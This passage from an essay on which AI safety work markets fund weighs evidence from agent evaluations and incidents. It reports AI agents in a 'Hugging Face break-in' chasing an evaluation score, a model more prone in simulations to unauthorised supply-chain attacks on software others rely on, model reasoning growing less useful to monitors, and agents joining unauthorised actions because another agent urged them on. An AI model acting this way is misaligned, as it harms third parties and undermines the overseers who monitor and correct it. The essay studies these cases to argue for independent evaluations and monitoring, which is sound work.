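Pinter asked AI models to estimate the parameters and got a single outcome with little diversion. That is weak evidence, since nobody has measured the real values. Prices also restrain an agent only if it cares about its owner's profit. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in were pursuing an evaluation score, and their work had no market price.

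The released GPT-6 Astra shows why the dispute is hard to settle. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Yet Mint reports that, in simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on). The model's written reasoning has also become less useful for monitoring, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

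Both sets of test results could be accurate. A model may break fewer rules in ordinary work and still do more damage in the rare cases where attacking someone else is the easiest way to finish a task. Customers see the ordinary work every day and might go years without seeing an attack. On this evidence, buyers of agents pay for real changes in how models behave, but mostly in situations they encounter.

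### Choosing safety work by what markets will not do

Outside researchers will usually change little by working on data leaks or everyday errors. But the earlier calculation of counterfactual effect left out time, and a problem that developers will eventually solve can still be worth working on. Suppose a problem does 100 units of harm a year and developers will fix it in three years, after the first scandal. Researchers who get it fixed after one year prevent 200 units of harm. If developers would have fixed it within three months, the researchers could prevent at most 25.

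The Hugging Face break-in was mostly a failure to use existing safety methods in time. OpenAI had monitors that would have raised the alarm, but somebody needed to insist on using them in internal tests. Rules for testing, inspectors with access to unreleased models and procedures for stopping a run might therefore have changed more than another research paper. OpenAI has since adopted such monitoring, so outside work is likely to matter more at developers that have not yet had an incident.

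Markets fund other safety work too narrowly. Developers already train agents to respect a customer's limits, so researchers can add tests in which an agent could finish its task fastest by using a third party's server without permission. The AI Security Institute's supply-chain simulations are an example. These tests cost little compared with training a model, and developers can use their existing methods to fix the problems the tests find.

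Outside work can still be needed on problems where companies spend heavily. Developers fund many safety evaluations, but they also benefit when the tests are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues point out that outside evaluators paid by the companies may also feel pressure to make the tests easy. They therefore suggest that governments and philanthropists support independent evaluations however much the companies spend.

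A safety problem may go unfunded for good reason, such as when nobody knows how to make progress on it. According to *Whose Safety?*, agent foundations, the theoretical study of concepts such as agency and optimisation, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once its leading supporter, moved away because it doubted that results would come in time. Other funders may also fill gaps in company research. The British government, for example, has put £59 million into one form of safety by design.

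Multi-agent safety looks more promising on both counts. Few papers cover it, no segment pays for it, and developers now have records of real agents cooperating without permission. In OpenAI's account, some agents dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead, while others refused to take part. If developers shared the records, researchers could study why the agents differed.

Funding work on obedience calls for more caution. *Misalignment or misuse? (2025)* warns that a large increase in funding for current alignment techniques could reduce the risk from misaligned systems but raise the risk of misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also help a criminal. Buyers already pay developers to make models follow instructions, so outside money is better spent on protections that work even when the buyer is the one misusing the model, such as removing dangerous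 knowledge from training data.

Some safety improvements need several companies to act together. Pinter finds that if all firms spend more on verifying what their agents do, the gain may disappear, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. In his model, a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can reduce diversion and the shared risk without lowering useful production. A single firm has no reason to shift enough money, since most of the reduction in shared risk goes to others. Research that makes verification cheaper would help each firm on its own, but agreements or rules that make all firms shift together would address the part that individual firms will not fund.
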